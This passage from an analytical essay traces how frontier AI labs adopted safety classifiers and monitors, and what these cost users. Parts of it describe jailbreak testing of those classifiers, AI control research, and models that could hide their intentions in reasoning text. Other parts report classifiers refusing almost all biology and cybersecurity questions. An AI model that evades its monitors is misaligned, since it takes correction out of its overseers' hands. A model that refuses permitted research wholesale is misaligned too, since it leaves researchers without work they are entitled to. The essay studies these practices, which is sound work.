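A more serious weakness is that Anthropic writes the policy, interprets it and can change it. In 2025 it interpreted "robust" as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and rejected stricter readings partly because they would be too burdensome for what they achieved. In 2026 it concluded that it might be unable to meet the requirements for later safety levels on its own. It then rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. By contrast, Anthropic says it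 had been able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost.

So Anthropic kept the commitment where a workable safeguard existed and revised it where none did. If the best classifier in May 2025 had still refused 44% of traffic, as the prototype did, the company probably would not have switched it on as a precaution. It might have delayed the model or read the policy differently. The policy probably sped up the work, but only because the problem turned out to be solvable.

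The policy is a more plausible explanation for why the classifiers stayed on. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. The tests don't prove that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is out before they finish. Under the policy, doubt is a reason for protection, so each new flagship model gets the classifiers. Anthropic developed the classifiers to meet a standard and now uses them as the standard, promising safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

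### OpenAI switched on a monitor before its policy required one

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. An appendix gives examples of suitable safeguards, which OpenAI says are only illustrative. They include separate models that monitor requests and answers, and automatic blocking, but also training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from it, and restricting access to trusted customers.

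How a company wants to sell a model limits which of these options it can use. Restricting access to trusted customers doesn't work for a product meant for everyone with a ChatGPT account. Removing knowledge could make the model worse for the biologists who pay for it. Monitoring lets a company launch widely and still claim to have kept its promise, which is a good reason to expect classifiers especially in mass-market products.

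OpenAI launched two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same month. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decided that neither reached High in any category. OpenAI says its framework therefore didn't call for a safeguards report, but that it deployed significant mitigations anyway. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes one of them, a "safety-focused reasoning monitor". Testers spent about 1,000 hours identifying unsafe conversations, and the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation did not include users who reword a blocked request and try again.

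By 18 June, monitors of this kind ran on every OpenAI product that used a frontier model, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). OpenAI therefore already had default safeguards for biology when it launched the two-tier monitor with ChatGPT agent in July. The April monitor also came out a month before Claude Opus 4, which is further evidence that OpenAI developed its system in parallel instead of copying Anthropic's.

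This comes closer than Claude Opus 4 to supporting the design view, since OpenAI added a weapons monitor to models that it had judged to be below its threshold. But OpenAI wrote in the models' system card that several of its tests put its models on the cusp of helping novices to create known biological threats, and that it expected to cross the line soon. In June it added that the early deployments had let it improve the monitor and fix problems with human review. OpenAI seems to have been preparing for when its models would cross the threshold. The design helped too, because a company can try out a detachable monitor in advance more easily than a change to the model itself.

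The deadline came on 17 July, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company as saying that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway. It then prepared an internal report on its safeguards, which the Safety Advisory Group relied on when it judged them sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records that the company gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same designation in August.

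OpenAI can also depart from its commitment. The company's leadership makes the final decision on a launch, which the advisory group can't veto but the board can reverse. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Competition could therefore weaken safeguards as well as spread them.

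### Google's trigger and its classifier concern different dangers

Google DeepMind's equivalent policy is its Frontier Safety Framework. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the framework's threshold for helping attackers, according to the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents hosted at MIT. On 1 August, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for a version that reasons for longer. Google's review found that this version, however, might have reached an early-warning threshold for CBRN weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The warning concerned "Uplift Level 1", the point at which a model could significantly help attackers with few resources.

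When a model is confirmed to have reached a threshold, Google's framework requires the company to prepare a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and an internal body has to approve it before release. The safeguards may include monitoring and jailbreak detection. But the detectors Google has described in most detail are the probes of Kramár and colleagues, which look for requests about cyberattacks. Their paper appeared in early 2026, and nothing published directly connects the probes to the August warning, which was about CBRN weapons.

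Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* partly links the company's safety framework to its cyber safeguards. The company studied past high-impact attacks, estimated what each step had cost the attackers, and asked how far AI could reduce those costs. It used the results to interpret its tests of the model and to estimate how well its safeguards worked. This suggests the framework influenced those safeguards, though Google may have built the probes without it.

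Google's record on another promise suggests that voluntary commitments don't always bind companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. A week after a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming", it still hadn't appeared. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Publishing a document late is a smaller failure than launching without a safeguard, but neither company delayed its launch until the document was ready.

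### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta's case fits the pressure view poorly. It released Llama Guard in December 2023, more than a year before it published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework says that Meta will not release a model in its "high" risk category and will try to bring the risk down to "moderate" first. METR quotes Meta as saying that mitigations for moderate-risk models will depend on test results and on how it releases the model. A classifier can't do much to help Meta keep a promise about downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. A threshold policy at Meta therefore need not lead to a default classifier, though this is untested because no one has publicly announced that a Meta model crossed a threshold.

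xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets a numerical condition. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on its internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The company could meet that condition with refusals, with filters or with both. METR quotes xAI's promise to use standard software and advanced AI "to detect and block potential abuses", which could easily describe a classifier but doesn't name one. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in the refusal tests, even with jailbreaks added. xAI found that warning the model about jailbreaks helped a great deal, because the model could then reason about the policy. Results like these could satisfy a limit on harmful answers without any separate detector, though they don't show that xAI runs none.

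None of the twelve companies on METR's list is based in mainland China, but the list covers only one kind of document and doesn't show that Chinese developers filter less. Alibaba's Qwen team released its own guard model in 2025. Chinese chatbots also have to follow government content rules, which could lead to widespread filtering without any policy about catastrophic risk.

| Developer | First policy | Trigger | Documented classifier |
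|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025, as a precaution | Paper in January 2025, default on Opus 4 in May |
| OpenAI | December 2023, revised April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025, as a precaution | Monitor for o3 in April 2025, two-tier monitor in July |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025, early warning only | Probes for cyberattack requests, described in early 2026 |
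| Meta | February 2025 | None announced | Llama Guard, December 2023, optional |
| xAI | 2025 | Limit on harmful answers before any deployment | Promise to "detect and block" abuse, method unspecified |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not on METR's list | Not established | Qwen3Guard, 2025, optional |

Anthropic clearly followed the sequence of promise, dangerous model and classifier. At OpenAI the classifier came slightly early, and at Google the sequence has a gap in the middle. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged rivals to adopt similar ones, and that some companies then implemented similar classifiers for biological weapons. The policies do look alike, but laboratories that train models of similar size at similar times will reach the same thresholds together, so the classifiers could have appeared within a few months of each other even without imitation.

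### What the law asks for

Law is the weakest part of this view, mostly because it came too late. The table lists four rules that people often give as reasons for companies to filter.

| Rule | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Appropriate safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks |
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | A published safety framework that the developer follows |
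| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and fast incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |

The EU code, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring classifiers. Under Measure 5.1, signatories agree to adopt safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release the model. The code's examples include monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs, training a model to refuse, and giving people access in stages. A signatory can therefore point to a classifier as evidence of compliance, but the code doesn't require one.

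California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations to them, reviews those mitigations before deployment and uses outside assessors. The text that METR quotes leaves the choice of mitigation to the developer. The law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. Harassment, sexual content and most of the other things that moderation services screen for fall well outside that definition.

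The words "implement" and "comply with" could still matter for classifiers, because a company whose framework says it screens traffic for weapons requests may be breaking the law if it quietly stops. Anthropic separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones, possibly for this reason. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. How strictly the law requires Anthropic to keep its classifiers depends on what the company puts in the compliance framework.

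New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could in principle check whether a promised classifier is running, which outsiders cannot easily do now. As of early December 2026, neither law has taken effect.

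None of the four rules was final when OpenAI launched the o3 monitor or Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. The companies could see regulation coming, and this may have influenced them somewhat. Governments had also applied softer pressure earlier. In 2023 Anthropic noted that its basic safeguards overlapped with voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But Anthropic complained in 2026 that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of the law drove the company's decisions.

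### The classifiers that came first

The pressure view explains the earlier generations less well. Perspective had been scoring comments since 2017, and OpenAI opened its moderation service in August 2022, 13 months before any company published a frontier safety policy. Llama Guard came three months after Anthropic's policy, but well before Meta's and before any of the four rules. These products mostly screened for hate, harassment, sexual content and violence, and had little to do with threats of catastrophe.

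Anthropic had something close to a default safeguard before its 2023 policy, which counts against treating the policy as the origin of the company's classifiers. In the policy's list of safeguards for existing models, Anthropic wrote that Claude.ai, its API and its distribution partners already used a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers. The company would consider switching it off only in a very small number of extremely low-risk cases.

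The earlier classifier may have been a different kind of safeguard, though. Anthropic wrote that it identified harmful text, but did not say that it stopped answers. A classifier that only identified text would fit with Claude's usual reliance on trained refusals in early 2025, and with the safeguards report of that May, in which Anthropic wrote that systems guarded by classifiers "were not the standard approach". If so, the policy turned a tool for finding bad users into one that blocks answers in real time, which is a real change but a smaller one than inventing the practice.

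The view that policies, law and product launches drove the spread is much easier to defend if it is limited to strict weapons classifiers, which did follow the policies. But most of the earlier spread of safety classifiers would then need another explanation.

### Ordinary risks and business customers

Ordinary commercial demand is the obvious candidate. A company that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers, write sexual content for children or say something that leads to a lawsuit. Inworld used OpenAI's moderation service on its virtual characters for reasons like these, and no policy on dangerous capabilities was involved.

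Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2023. Before describing its existing safeguards, including the classifier, it said that models without catastrophic capabilities still posed "trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks". The legal risk here is the familiar one that a business will be liable for what its product does. The AI Alliance survey, whose respondents emphasized legal and regulatory reasons, is consistent with this explanation.

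Cohere is perhaps the best example. Its policy lists safety classifiers, blocklists and filters against prompt injection, together with human review. The harms it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which would worry a business customer. No capability threshold could have triggered Cohere's classifiers, because it hadn't set one, and METR does not count it among the nine companies that have. Amazon also lists its moderation of inputs and outputs among its current safeguards, and describes it as a first and last line of defence and a quick way to respond to new threats.

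The evidence for commercial demand is still thin. No company publishes how many contracts it won because it had a filter, or lost because it lacked one. Customers also push against filtering, which is why Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted businesses. A pharmaceutical company, for example, would presumably prefer a model that never blocks a question about toxins.

That conflict is also why ordinary demand can't easily explain the strict classifiers of 2025. A shop or a bank benefits when its chatbot refuses to be abusive, but gets almost nothing from a refusal to discuss pathogens, which none of its customers will ask about. The damage from a biological attack would fall mostly on people who have no contract with the AI company. The company might worry about its reputation or be sued, but an attack is so unlikely in any given quarter that the company would probably put off the safeguard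 under normal budgeting. A rule that blocks the next launch until the safeguard is ready makes that delay harder.

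## The view that this was not fast adoption of safety research

Both earlier views try to explain why safety classifiers spread quickly. A sceptic can reply that there is little to explain, because the usual start date is too late, the companies were mostly adopting their own work, and filters would have arrived without safety researchers. Each argument is partly right, but they count against different claims.

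### Where the clock starts

Several estimates of the lag are defensible. The shortest is the 111 days from the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper to Claude Opus 4, and earlier starting points give much longer lags.

| Starting point | In use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 111 days |
| Anthropic seeks testers for an unreleased safeguard, August 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 287 days |
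| Llama Guard paper, December 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 17 months |
| Anthropic's first scaling policy, September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 20 months |
| OpenAI's moderation paper, August 2022 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 33 months |
| Perspective API for website comments, 2017 | OpenAI's moderation service, August 2022 | about 5 years |
| Linear probes (Alain and Bengio), October 2016 | Gemini, by January 2026 | at most 9¼ years |

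The Gemini figure is a maximum, because the probes were already in use when Google's paper appeared.

One way to choose between these rows is to ask whether a company could have deployed the method at the start date. With linear probes in 2016, it clearly could not have. Alain and Bengio were studying what information the layers of a neural network hold, and Kramár and colleagues describe probing as a diagnostic technique that researchers only recently turned into a safety monitor. Even in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues thought it unclear whether methods that use a model's internals could by themselves match text classifiers against universal jailbreaks. Most of the nine years had passed before anyone had a probe that a company could have relied on.

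Llama Guard is stronger evidence that adoption was not fast, because in December 2023 it could already do much of what Anthropic's classifiers did 17 months later. The best counterargument is that a strict weapons filter would probably have been unusable then, since even Anthropic's later prototype refused far too many requests.

The right start date depends on the claim. January 2025 is about right for the claim that strict weapons classifiers went into use soon after they became practical. The claim that chatbot classifiers went quickly from research to standard practice requires a start date in 2022 or 2023, which makes the lag two or three years. In January 2026, 25 months after Llama Guard, Kramár and colleagues called separate monitors "now standard for frontier models", though the only system cards they cited in support were Anthropic's and Google's.

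Alain and Bengio's paper is also an early piece of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model). Counting from 2016 therefore adds the same number of years to the adoption times of both interpretability and Google's monitors, so it can't show which spread faster.

### The adopters wrote the papers

In all the fast cases, the research came from a developer's own staff. Markov and colleagues worked at OpenAI, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Sharma and colleagues were nearly all at Anthropic too, and the few others were independent or worked at Haize Labs, a company that attacked prototypes of the system for Anthropic. On this argument, publication came near the end of product development, and the 111 days measure how long Anthropic took to finish a system it had mostly built.

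The dates support this. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited outsiders to attack a "next-generation system" that the company had developed but not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) dates the announcement to 8 August 2024. Anthropic didn't call the system a classifier, but the top reward of $15,000, the invitation-only format and the focus on universal jailbreaks all match the test that Sharma and colleagues later described. Sharma and colleagues had first tried a simpler design, an ordinary language model prompted to act as a classifier, and had outside testers attack it, so the August system could have been either one.

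If it was an early version of the same safeguard, the published lag leaves out everything before the paper:

published lag = full lag − time from working system to publication

111 days = 287 days − 176 days

About three fifths of the known 287 days had therefore passed before the paper appeared. That total is a minimum, because Anthropic already had something to test in August.

Companies also decide when to publish, which can further distort the measured lag. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former laboratory staff, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that new rules at Google DeepMind included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a company holds a paper for six months while its engineers install the method, the measured lag is six months too short. Nothing shows that the embargo applied to the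 Gemini probe paper, and the essay acknowledges that parts of its argument are speculative.

Unpublished research is a more serious source of distortion. Suppose a laboratory starts ten safety projects, drops eight, and publishes the two that it is about to ship. Every published method would then show a very short lag between publication and deployment, although most of the research was never deployed. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that robustness research may be more likely than other kinds to stay unpublished, because attackers could learn from it.

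The best reply is that research doesn't reach a product just because the researchers and the product team share an employer. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 named people for adding probes to the live Gemini system, about twice as many as wrote the paper. And plenty of in-house safety research hasn't reached a product. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Some were about debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too early in its development to help with deployed systems, though the researchers studying it had the same employers as those working on classifiers. Working in-house may be necessary for research to reach a product within a few months, but it isn't enough.

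### From one organisation's paper to another's product

A fairer measure of how research spreads is the time one organisation takes to use another's published work. Of the few clear cases, Google's probe is the best documented.

The probe that Google selected combines two ideas from elsewhere. The first is to average scores over a short window of tokens and keep the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this method in June 2025, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and believed nobody had used it in a probe before. They developed it on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, so they didn't need access to Gemini. The second idea, from a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, is to let the probe learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

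If the probe in the live system resembles the selected one, the first idea took at most seven months to go from one team's paper to another company's product. Kramár and colleagues write only that their findings "informed" the deployment, so the live version may differ. Similar ideas are also older, since text classifiers were taking maximums over short windows by 2014.

Google also learned from Anthropic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported that a linear probe could match a separate classifier about 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra compute. It also proposed using the probe as the first stage of a cascade. Google had a probe-based system in production within about a year, but it preferred a different design, so it adopted the general approach more than the specific method.

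Seven months to a year is longer than 111 days, but about the same as the 287 days Anthropic needed from a known working system. On this evidence, the outside route isn't obviously slower when both routes are timed from something that works. But the comparison favors the outside route, because copying the windowing idea takes a few lines of code, whereas copying a whole constitutional classifier means writing the rules and generating the training data. HaloGuard 1.0, an optional tool, took about a year and a half.

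A second company may hear of an idea before it is published. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" between laboratories. If Google's researchers knew about the work before publication, the true lag was longer.

### Would companies have filtered anyway?

The third argument is that classifiers did spread quickly, but for ordinary business reasons. Delaney and colleagues asked what a company would gain from each type of safety research in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. Robustness did well on all three. A model that behaves unpredictably can embarrass its maker, as Microsoft found when its Bing chatbot threatened users under the name Sydney, and customers in high-stakes fields won't buy a system they can't rely on. Delaney and colleagues expected robustness to be "key to further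 commercializing AI systems", even where it makes a model more cautious.

The sceptic is probably right about ordinary harms, since the early comment and chatbot filters did not depend on a theory of catastrophic risk. Greenblatt's view that misuse safeguards looked achievable and served the companies' interests also supports the sceptic.

Better general-purpose models may also have made the later classifiers easier to build. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the same series and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. As models improve and get cheaper, a company can build a better filter without any new safety idea. It might simply instruct a good model to look for dangerous requests, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

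In early 2025, however, instructions alone did not work as well as training. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were only prompted to classify: one with a plain instruction, one told to reason before deciding, and one given 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, refused less of the ordinary traffic and used less computing power. Without the research, a company could still have had a filter at that time, but it would have been worse on all three measures. That advantage may well shrink as general models improve.

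The parts of the system have mixed origins. Generating training examples from written rules seems to come partly from safety research. Anthropic had already used a written constitution to train its models' behaviour, a technique that Delaney and colleagues class as a way for AI to supervise AI. But by 2022 OpenAI's moderation team was also using GPT-3 to write synthetic examples for an ordinary commercial service. Anthropic's main addition was to generate nearly all the harmful examples this way and to write rules for allowed content too. Someone building a weapons filter for commercial reasons would have faced the same shortage of real examples and might have found the same solution, perhaps a year or two later.

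Safety research contributed to cascades as well. Kramár and colleagues trace one line of work to a 2023 paper by Greenblatt and others on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. Its method combined a weak but trusted model, a strong but untrusted one, and human reviewers. But the principle of starting with the check that uses the fewest resources is much older, so engineers could have reached it without the work on control.

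Large-scale testing for weapons misuse owes most to people worried about catastrophe. When Anthropic launched its programme in August 2024, Axios reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Bug bounties were already common in cybersecurity, and ChatGPT had been on sale for well over a year, so companies had had time to copy the practice. Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and tied the work to the ASL-3 safeguards in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, published between the paper and the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have built a classifier without these tests, but it would have had little idea how long it would withstand attempts to bypass it.

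This suggests that companies would have filtered chatbots anyway, but that safety researchers got strict filters for weapons content introduced sooner. We can only guess how much sooner. Commercial pressure had produced no public equivalent by mid-2024, but it would presumably have risen sharply after a serious incident.

It is also hard to say what AI companies would have built in a world without safety researchers, because the leading companies would have been different. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but they left company values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect research priorities.

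### Safety methods aimed at the model's own conduct

If the sceptic is right, methods that bring a company little commercial benefit should reach practice slowly or not at all. Classifiers protect against misuse by users, so a better test is a method for detecting faults in the company's own model, such as deception or sabotage.

Delaney and colleagues counted 19 papers on interpretability, almost a quarter of their sample. They thought customers would barely notice progress in the field, though it might help with hiring. Templeton and colleagues, whose 2024 paper they discuss, found features for deception and power-seeking inside a medium-sized model but made modest claims about practical safety benefits.

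Anthropic says that by October 2026 all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, included evidence from interpretability. That was less than three years after Templeton and colleagues' paper. The gap may be much shorter, because Anthropic's update doesn't give the date of the first such card. The gap is longer than 111 days but comparable to the time from OpenAI's moderation paper to Claude Opus 4.

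Interpretability evidence, however, is easier to adopt than a classifier, because it is used in an assessment before release and places no burden on users. It also constrains Anthropic less, because the company can publish a worrying result and still decide to launch.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read that text for signs of bad intentions. In 2025 OpenAI warned that models could learn to hide their intentions in this text, and researchers from several organisations followed with a joint warning. These warnings give a starting date for measuring the lag between research and adoption, but they don't establish when, or whether, anyone began using such monitoring routinely.

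Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling untrusted AI systems up to July 2024. If Anthropic meets its target, the step from almost no published company research to broad internal monitoring will have taken about two and a half years. This monitoring would cover Anthropic's internal work rather than its customers' conversations.

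These examples fit the sceptic's prediction only loosely. Methods aimed at the model's own conduct seem to have taken longer to adopt than weapons classifiers, but they were adopted faster than commercial incentives alone would suggest. The launch of Claude Opus 4, for example, brought Anthropic's first default weapons classifiers, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Claude 4 was also the first family of models to get a live alignment assessment during training. That assessment found some harmful tendencies in the model itself.

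In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do little in three areas without outside support. One was "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault such as deceptiveness so that they can study it. Two years later, Anthropic was using model organisms to test the safety arguments in its risk reports, though less extensively than it had planned. That counts against a purely commercial account of adoption, at least for Anthropic. It could also mean that Anthropic is unusually willing to adopt safety research, in which case its 111 days are a poor guide to how other companies behave.

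Anthropic has also reported that it tried checking samples of its later training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running them routinely. Companies rarely publish results like this, but a fair comparison of adoption lags would have to include them.

### What studies of the literature can show

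*Whose Safety?* (2026), one of several studies that count safety publications, gives some support to the view that adoption was not fast. It sorted safety papers by topic and year. Work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% of the papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability fell from 56% to 33%. The study attributes this to growth in research on safeguards and red teaming as companies deployed chatbots. If so, products drove research at least as much as research changed products, and a short lag between the two would be expected. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, but the overall shift is large.

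In company research, by contrast, robustness made up only 13% of the papers (ten) in Delaney and colleagues' sample in the two and a half years before constitutional classifiers appeared. Someone who judged the companies' priorities by their publications would probably not have predicted that their most prominent new safeguard would come from robustness research. That fits the suspicion that the companies were doing more defensive work than they published.

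The counts are rough. In an online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a member of the team explained that they had accepted each company's own definition of a paper. The count therefore includes some of Anthropic's short research updates, but might have excluded similar notes from a company with a stricter definition. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) also compared companies by what they publish. One commenter pointed out that laboratories publish little of their work on language model capabilities, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. DeepMind's share of safety papers therefore looks low regardless of what its staff actually do.

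Researchers publish less about what happens after release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. In their summary for the AI Disclosures Project, they report that 96% of the companies' safety research dealt with matters before deployment, such as alignment and testing. The other 4% covered harms that might appear only in real use, such as misinformation or bad medical advice. A language model sorted the papers, and the categories weren't designed for studying safety classifiers. Still, if companies publish this little about their products in use, the literature is weak evidence of when a safeguard became routine.

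Needing the most capable models also doesn't explain well why some methods were adopted faster than others. In a set of 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, a language model labeled only 13 as needing a frontier model for their central result. The share was highest for control and monitoring, at about 9%. Nearly nine in ten interpretability papers could have used weaker models or none. These labels are approximate, since a person who checked ten of them agreed exactly on five, and the set leaves out unpublished company work. But if the labels are roughly right, most safety research didn't have to wait for better models, and the longer delays must have other main causes, such as cost, unclear benefits or a lack of interest.

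### Records that would settle the dispute

Internal start dates would be the most useful evidence for judging how fast adoption was. For each safety method, a company could record when it first assigned staff, when a prototype first ran on real traffic, and when the safeguard first affected users. If Anthropic began work on classifiers in mid-2024, the work was fast. If it began soon after its September 2023 policy, the full lag is about 20 months, which is no longer remarkable compared with the lag for interpretability.

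The same records would have to cover projects the company abandoned, or the comparison would include only successes. They should also show where each idea came from. A design document that cites McKenzie and colleagues would be much better evidence of outside influence than a reference added when the paper was written up.

Outsiders can't collect most of this. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep their usage records private, including data on when guardrails trigger, and recommend giving auditors and researchers different levels of access. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access to internal information. Such evaluators could gather development dates at several companies and publish only the lags, without revealing how any safeguard works.

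The most useful evidence on whether filtering would have happened anyway would come from developers that sell capable models but employ few safety researchers and have made no promises about catastrophic risk. Internal dates wouldn't answer that question. If these developers switched on weapons classifiers at about the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI, before any law encouraged it, commercial reasons were probably enough. If they screen only for abuse and sexual content, safety researchers probably deserve much of the credit for weapons classifiers.

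## What the classifiers cost, and who pays

On average, safety classifiers seem to be cheap to run and rarely get in users' way, as one would expect if they spread because they were easy to add. But they use compute, delay responses, wrongly block some work, and require people who want an exemption to prove their identity. The company pays for most of the compute, while the other burdens fall mostly on a fairly small group of biologists, security workers and programmers.

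### Compute and delay

Compute is the easiest cost to measure and probably the least important now, since Anthropic's estimates of the overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% within a year. Staff time may matter more. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

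Users also sometimes pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the answer begins, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply. The first charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked question about a 100,000-token file would cost about a dollar, not counting the weaker model's reply. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage are free. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for, but doesn't give the rates.

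Classifiers usually add little delay within a conversation, unless a flag makes the system rerun the request on another model. The more serious delays last days or months, when some users wait for an exemption or everyone waits for a model whose safeguards aren't ready. A crude classifier can shorten the wait for the model, which was Anthropic's main argument for the way it launched Fable 5.

### How a low average hides a high local cost

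Suppose a company refuses 0.05% of all traffic, the rate in Anthropic's month-long trial. If every refusal falls on the 1% of traffic that concerns biology, the company is refusing 5% of biology requests. In general,

local refusal rate = r × k / s,

where r is the share of all traffic refused, k is the share of those refusals that fall on the subject, and s is the subject's share of traffic. Now suppose that half of the refusals fall on professional research, which makes up 0.1% of traffic. The company then refuses a quarter of researchers' requests, and its overall rate is still 0.05%.

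These shares are invented, but some concentration is unavoidable because classifiers target particular subjects. If each request has an independent 5% chance of refusal, someone who asks 20 biology questions in one conversation has a 64% chance of at least one refusal. Refusals probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but more heavily. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can then trigger another flag.

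The average block rate can also fall because the people the classifier would block most often choose another model, even though the classifier has become no better for them. Anthropic recommends against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, so many biology researchers presumably use something else from the start.

Independent tests of Fable 5 at launch show how far an average can mislead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several testing organisations. One of them, Vals AI, scored the model in two ways:

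| Test | Blocked questions go to a weaker model | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's score by about a fifth of a point overall and almost 38 points in science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be true, since most sessions involve neither subject.

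### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted partners. At first, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and partly because the models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this type of virus for delivery, so the ability could help a gene therapist, but it could also help someone trying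 to design a dangerous virus.

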